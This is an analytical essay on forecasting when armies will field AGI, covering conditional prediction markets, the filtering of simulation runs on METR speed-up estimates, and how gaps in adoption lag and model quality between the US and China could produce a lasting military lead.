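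The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that the prices would be ordinary conditional probabilities. Suppose traders bet on nuclear war under the condition that President Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other and the evidence, from the order itself, that Trump was willing to take other risks. Dynomight credits *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) with first making the point in full generality. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers the confusion serious enough to cripple futarchy by itself.

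Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that the problem remains even if everyone agrees in advance to follow the market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. If the truth about coin B comes out before trading ends, the organisers will flip it only if it always lands heads. A contract on coin B bought for less than $1 then either makes money or is refunded, so traders will bid far more than 60 cents for it, even though coin A is more likely to land heads given what they know now.

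When someone tried this with real traders, they bid the price of coin B far above that of coin A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result and calculates the bias himself. He argues that it arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone decides. To avoid the bias, the organisers could announce the decision time just before deciding, let people with inside information trade, or make some decisions at random. If the time is uncertain, they could run a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In the coin experiment, the prices were right when the market closed because everyone knew by then what coin B was.

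Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think the flaw can be fixed, but Dynomight says every fix has drawbacks. For armed forces, these look serious. Officials can't openly trade on classified information, and no ministry would draw lots to decide whether to start an AGI programme (though it might do so to choose which brigades get a tool first). Hanson's remedies also concern decisions, and the army doesn't decide when AGI arrives. The price in a market on the adoption lag given arrival in 2027 would reflect what such an early date implies about rivalry, however well the organisers timed the market. Dynomight's advice to treat these prices as observational data, one piece of evidence among several, seems right for this purpose.

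### Updating once AGI has arrived

Once AGI arrives, the planner keeps only the cases that match its arrival date. The table shows the army example for a 2027 arrival, under independence and the two extreme pairings.

| Assumption | Median fielding date beforehand | Lags still possible | Median after arrival in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and lag are independent | 2044 | 1, 3, 7, 15, 40 years | 2034 |
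| Earliest arrival goes with fastest adoption | 2039 | 1 year | 2028 |
| Earliest arrival goes with slowest adoption | 2044 | 40 years | 2067 |

In the last row, the earliest possible arrival moves the median fielding date 23 years *later*. Before arrival, the first and last rows have the same median, so a planner who needs only the median could ignore the difference between them. After arrival in 2027, their medians differ by 33 years. Work on the dependence is therefore useful mainly once the arrival date is known, but forecasters should record their conditional forecasts before then, so that hindsight can't affect them.

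The planner can also learn about the lag when AGI has not arrived. In the two-regime model, if 2029 ends without AGI, only slow progress remains possible, so the lag must be 15 or 40 years, even though nobody has learned anything directly about the army.

The time already waited also provides information about the lag. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2027, that the lag is independent of the arrival date, and that the army still hasn't fielded AGI eight years later. This rules out lags of 1, 3 and 7 years. The remaining possibilities are 15 and 40 years, which leave 7 or 32 years to go. The expected remaining wait has therefore risen from 13.2 years at the start to (7 + 32) / 2 = 19.5 years.

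The remaining wait depends on the shape of the lag distribution's tail. If the only possible lags were 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 years, an army still waiting after eight years would have one year left. With an exponential lag, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long the army has waited. When the planner is unsure of the yearly rate of adoption, as in the earlier formula P(L > x) = 7 / (7 + x), the median remaining wait starts at 7 years and grows by a year for every year that passes, so after eight years it is 15 years.

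Delay also raises the chance that the army will never field the capability. Suppose this chance was 10% when AGI arrived. After eight years without fielding, it is 10% / (10% + 90% × 40%), or about 22%. In the earlier mixture of software and hardware efforts, three years without fielding raise the chance that the capability needs new hardware from 40% to 93%, and the chance of never fielding it from 15% to 35%, because all the successful software efforts would have finished by then. A staff that postpones its target date by a year every year ignores this information.

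### Filtering the runs of a simulation

To make the same update in a simulation, the analyst draws the inputs and runs the model as usual, keeps only the runs that match what has since happened, and calculates the median and percentiles from those. Keeping only the five of the 25 fielding dates that follow arrival in 2027 was an example of this method.

Lifland and colleagues did this on a larger scale in November 2026. They left their model and its input ranges unchanged and selected the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the figure they had derived from METR's report. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the selected runs, the median arrival date was February 2027.

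That is earlier than the group's straight-line projection, partly because the filtered runs include further speed-up from automation, and partly because most of them reach 1.7 with AI that already has unusually good *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. In the typical run, AI's research taste matches that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Reasons to doubt that milestone are also reasons to doubt the February date.

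The group then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026. The forecast moved later, because in the runs that matched only the November figure, the speed-up had typically grown faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. One observation indicates how far AI has come but leaves its pace largely uncertain. An analyst could filter a model of military adoption in the same way, first on the date when a company gave the army access and then on the date when the first brigade used the system.

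Filtering on an unlikely event leaves few runs. If 4% of 10,000 runs meet the condition, 400 remain, and the 95% margin of error on a probability near 50% grows from about one percentage point to about five. If a second condition removes three-quarters of those, the margin is about ten points. The analyst can reduce the margin by running the model more times.

More seriously, a strict filter treats the observation as exact, even though METR gives a wide range and its report contains redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

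The usual remedy is to weight each run by how likely the reported figure would be if that run were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of runs are fast and 96% slow, and that evaluators would report a figure as high as METR's in 80% of the fast cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the slow ones. The chance that progress is really fast is then

(4% × 80%) / (4% × 80% + 96% × 10%) = 25%.

A strict filter would have made the probability 100%. The difference is largest when the model assigned the event a low probability, because even a modest rate of mistaken reports then produces more false alarms than correct reports.

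### When the model gave the event less than 4%

A surprise this large has three ordinary explanations: the model may be sound and something unlikely happened, METR's estimate may be too high, or the model may be wrong. Filtering assumes the first. It keeps the runs that matched METR's estimate, even if they did so for the wrong reason, and uses them to forecast what comes next.

A planner can avoid relying on that assumption by keeping more than one model. Suppose that, before the surprise, the planner gives 90% of the weight to a model that puts the event's chance at 4%, and 10% to a cruder model that puts it at 40%. Multiplying each weight by the chance gives 3.6% for the first model and 4% for the cruder one, so the cruder model's weight rises to 53% after the event, a shift the planner would miss by filtering only the first model.

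The other methods that Lifland and colleagues tried mostly agree on 2027, which is somewhat reassuring, though several rely on the same report or on Anthropic's own figures. The group also looked for the fault in its model's inputs and structure, but it describes that analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Until it does, the February date deserves less trust than an ordinary model median. The filter did not use Naam's evidence of slower progress on real work at OpenAI and Google, and that evidence is a reason to keep some slower runs.

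When Lifland and colleagues published the failed forecast in August, they wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were progressing.

That criticism has a mathematical basis. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In the army example, the chance of fielding by 2035 will become 60%, 40%, 40%, 0% or 0% once the arrival date is known, and these average to today's 28%. A single large update is consistent with this rule. A forecaster whose updates keep going in the same direction is probably leaving out something predictable, and should move the forecast further now instead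 of waiting for the next report.

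## From one country's fielding date to a gap between rivals

Whether the United States will be stronger than China when it fields AGI depends on the gap between the two countries' fielding dates. A forecast of the US date alone doesn't provide that gap.

### The arrival date cancels out

Let T be the date on which AGI arrives anywhere in the world, and let L_A and L_B be the adoption lags of two rivals, A and B. Then

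gap = (T + L_B) − (T + L_A) = L_B − L_A.

A positive gap means A fields AGI first. Because T cancels out, uncertainty about when AGI arrives affects when a gap opens but not how long it lasts.

These lags include any wait for access to AGI. It can be clearer to separate out that wait by giving each country its own arrival date, T_A or T_B, on which it first has a system that meets the definition. Each lag then starts from that country's own date, and

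gap = (T_B − T_A) + (L_B − L_A).

Suppose both countries get AGI on the same day, so the first bracket is zero, and each country's lag is independently 1, 3, 7, 15 or 40 years, as in the army example. The table shows the size of the gap in years for the 25 equally likely pairs.

| | B takes 1 year | B takes 3 | B takes 7 | B takes 15 | B takes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 year | 0 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 39 |
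| A takes 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 37 |
| A takes 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 33 |
| A takes 15 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 25 |
| A takes 40 | 39 | 37 | 33 | 25 | 0 |

Twelve of the 25 gaps are at least 10 years, so the chance of a gap that long is 48%. The median is 8 years. The gaps arise even though neither country is better at adoption, since their lags have the same distribution. If the possible lags were 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 years, the gap would never exceed 4 years. The size of the gap depends on how far apart the lags are, so two armies that both took exactly 40 years would have no gap.

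Every gap of 25 years or more in the table involves one army that takes 40 years. To estimate the chance of a very long gap, a planner therefore has to focus on how an army might fail to adopt AGI for decades, much more than on how quickly the best army could adopt it.

The gap opens when the first of the two armies fields AGI. With the example's five arrival dates, the median opening date is 2039, five years before the median fielding date for either army alone, because the gap opens after the shorter of the two lags. If every arrival date were ten years later, the median opening date would be 2049 and the table would stay the same.

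Arrival dates do matter for the length of the gap if the lags depend on them. In the earlier model with two regimes, each army takes 1 or 3 years in a race, so the gap is at most two years. Under slow progress, each takes 15 or 40 years, and the gap is 25 years half the time. An early arrival would then be a reason to expect a short gap.

### The value of a head start

If A gets AGI a year before B, A fields first in 60% of cases and B in 40%. If they got AGI simultaneously, each would field first in 40% of cases and they would tie in the other 20%, so the one-year lead only breaks the ties in A's favor. Even a five-year lead raises A's chance of fielding first only to 68%. If lags instead ranged from 5 to 9 years, a five-year lead would guarantee that A fields first.

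A head start matters much only if it is long compared with the difference between the rivals' adoption lags. There is some evidence on how long a head start might be between the United States and China.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Nobody can measure the difference between two countries' AGI arrival dates before AGI exists, so the usual substitute is the gap between their current models. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

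In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, the gap was only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so its estimate is probably the better one. (CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the contest, but Epoch's average is close to its figure.)

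The gap also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model released in June with older American ones. Overall, the Chinese model matched an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months, but in cyber skills it matched one from February, a lag of four months.

When models are improving quickly, one that is a few months behind can perform much worse. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2% in British and American tests in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

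According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found in October that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on LiveBench, a general benchmark, compared with about 9% in May. The formula for the fielding gap requires a length of time, so these percentages can't go into it. A gap as small as 3% might take a month or a year to close, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

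Two other estimates do give a time, about four months, but they measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. One is Epoch AI's average since January 2026. The other is 4.4 months, from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so both estimates are relevant. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its study partly advocacy.

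Short-term movements are a poor guide to the gap between rivals. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months, partly because of American export controls on chips.

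In the army example, a head start of four to nine months would have the same effect as one of a year. It would decide which side fields first only if their lags are equal, because unequal lags differ by at least two years. A fielding gap of many years would therefore have to come from the lags, or from a gap between models much larger than it has been since 2023.

This proxy has two limitations. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek covers publicly released models, and a company in either country may have something better that it hasn't released. A lead of the same number of months could also represent more progress in future. If AI progress runs at twice its old pace, as METR estimates it does at Anthropic, a seven-month lead equals 14 months of progress at the old pace.

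A country that has a model may still lack the computing power to run it for a whole army. Anyone may download Kimi K3, for example, but Mozilla's suggested set-up for it needs 64 or more AI chips. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how much AI output each country can sustain at a given quality, and how long it would take a government to redirect computing power to national purposes in an emergency. Both measures would be useful additions to benchmark scores.

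None of these figures measures adoption. In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". He argued that in most military revolutions, working out how to use a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version. If he is right, adoption is a more important part of the fielding gap than the part that has been measured best.

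### What links rivals' lags

The calculations so far treat the two lags as independent. If σ_A and σ_B now stand for the standard deviations of the two countries' lags, and ρ for the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the gap follows from

σ_gap² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The last term is subtracted here, not added as in the formula for a single fielding date. A positive correlation therefore reduces the uncertainty in the gap between two countries, although it increases the uncertainty in one country's fielding date. If each country's lag has a standard deviation of 10 years, the gap has a standard deviation of 14.1 years when the lags are independent and 10 years when their correlation is 0.5.

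Copying is one reason to expect a link. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

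Theft of this kind would bring the two arrival dates closer together, but the thief's military units would still have to learn to use the system. The thief would also need hardware. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's binding constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for the shortage.

An army can copy its rival's methods as well as its software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army that is behind can always copy the leader within five years of seeing AGI in use, so the gap can't exceed five years. If copying has only a 50% chance of working, the chance of a gap of at least ten years is 24%, half the chance without copying.

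A war involving both countries has a similar effect. Suppose war breaks out ten years after AGI arrives, and any army that hasn't yet fielded AGI does so within two years. Lags of 15 and 40 years both become 12, and the chance of a gap of at least ten years falls from 48% to 16%. In the remaining cases, one army fielded AGI after a single year and the other did so only after war broke out.

Some shared causes don't affect the gap. If a treaty delays both armies by three years, the delay cancels out for the same reason the arrival date does.

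A delay that affects only one side can widen the gap or change which side is likely to lead. Suppose export controls add five years to B's lag. In the army example, the chance of a gap of at least ten years stays at 48%, but A leads in two-thirds of those cases instead of half. With lags of 5 to 9 years, the same controls would raise the average gap from 1.6 years to 5. A legal dispute that cut A's army off from the best domestic supplier would lengthen A's lag in the same way.

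Scholars disagree about which kind of cause will dominate. If commercially driven AI spreads quickly, as Horowitz suggested it might, the gap will be narrow. Ding and Dafoe, who stress civilian industry, reply that armies that fall behind don't necessarily catch up. Both views could be partly right, since models could spread in months while the ability to use them spreads over decades.

In practice, a planner can list these shared causes and put them into the simulation directly, as the two-regime model does with a race.

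### How long a gap has to last

A fielding gap does not by itself shift the balance of power. If A fields AGI in 2040 and B in 2042, A may spend most of those two years learning to use it. A forecast of the balance therefore needs a *minimum duration*, the number of years a lead must last before it changes what either side could achieve in a war. The analyst can add this minimum to a Monte Carlo simulation as follows.

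1. Draw an arrival date for each country, or one date for both, and then draw the two lags with any links between them.
2. Calculate the two fielding dates and the gap.
3. Draw a minimum duration from its own distribution, since that is uncertain too.
4. If the gap is at least that long, record a shift, the name of the leader, and the date on which the lead reaches the minimum. Otherwise record "no shift".
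5. If only one country ever fields AGI, treat the gap as endless. If neither does, record "no shift".

The next table shows how much the minimum matters when both countries get AGI at the same time. The last column uses the war that starts ten years after arrival.

| Minimum duration | Lags of 1, 3, 7, 15 or 40 years | Lags of 5 to 9 years | Lags of 1 to 40 years, cut short by war |
|---|---|---|---|
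| 1 year | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| 3 years | 72% | 24% | 64% |
| 5 years | 64% | 0% | 56% |
| 10 years | 48% | 0% | 16% |
| 20 years | 32% | 0% | 0% |

If the minimum lead that matters is one year, the first two sets of lags give the same answer. If it is five years, the first gives 64% and the second gives zero. A planner who believes short leads matter can therefore worry less about the chance of very slow adoption.

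Step 5 is easy to forget. If each army independently has a 10% chance of never fielding AGI, both field it in 81% of cases and exactly one does in 18%. The chance of a gap of at least ten years is then 81% × 48% + 18%, or about 57%. An analyst who drops the runs with a missing date would report 48%.

The simulation can also estimate the chance of a shift by a given date. In the basic example, there is a 24% chance that one army will have had AGI to itself for at least ten years by 2050. This requires the leader to field AGI by 2040 and its rival to take at least ten years longer.

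Choosing the minimum is the hardest part. Qian met several people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China so that the United States could slow down AI development. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She was asking about the pace of AI research, but military planners face much the same question. A wide distribution would reflect this uncertainty. If the minimum is equally likely to be one year or ten, the chance of a shift in the first column is (80% + 48%) / 2 = 64%.

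It may help to consider one capability at a time. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cyber security, and ordinary elsewhere. If only one country has a new way into an opponent's networks, a few weeks could be enough for it to do serious damage, whereas a better ship design is useless until the ships are built.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

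Some writers would set the minimum very low. Pruet and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, as examining how rapid AI progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. The leader's AI would speed up its own research, so a lead of a few months could keep growing.

Pruet and colleagues add a mechanism that doesn't require runaway research. Some military situations contain traps, in which a move looks attractive and the harm appears only several decisions later. If A's AI can plan far enough ahead to see such traps and B's can't, A can set traps that B can't avoid. The advantage would appear suddenly, once the difference in planning depth is large enough. They also observe that frontier models have tended to improve at many skills together. If that continues, the first country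 to cross one important threshold will probably be the first to cross others.

The opposing view is that adversaries adapt and that having a technology first rarely decides a war. Scharre's example is Ukraine, which spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats, sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions, and largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet. This shows that a much weaker navy can counter a stronger one cheaply. The example is only indirect evidence about AGI, which might help its owner foresee such countermeasures.

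Nuclear weapons give a stronger reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. A country with missile submarines can retaliate even after losing a conventional war, as long as the submarines stay hidden. This deterrent would survive a rival's lead in staff planning but might not survive one in undersea sensing.

Rivals may also act before a lead begins. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the prospect of one state dominating all others would be an unacceptable threat and would require a new security regime. A country that is behind might strike first. If the attack crippled the leader's AI, it would lengthen the leader's adoption lag and could put the attacker ahead.

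The simulation can include countermeasures by ending the lead when the rival fields AGI or finds an effective counter, whichever comes first. Suppose a counter takes 2, 5 or 20 years with equal probability, regardless of the lags. If the lead must last at least five years to produce a shift, the chance of a shift falls from 64% to about 43%. If it must last only one year, the chance stays at 80%, because every counter takes at least two years. People who agree on every lag and countermeasure could therefore still get very different forecasts if they disagree about whether a short lead is decisive.

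A government may also misjudge the gap. Scharre points out that rivals can easily count each other's ships and tanks but can't easily tell whose algorithms are better. Each could believe it is ahead, which he thinks could make war more likely. A country that wrongly believes its opponent is about to pull ahead might attack even if the true gap is zero.
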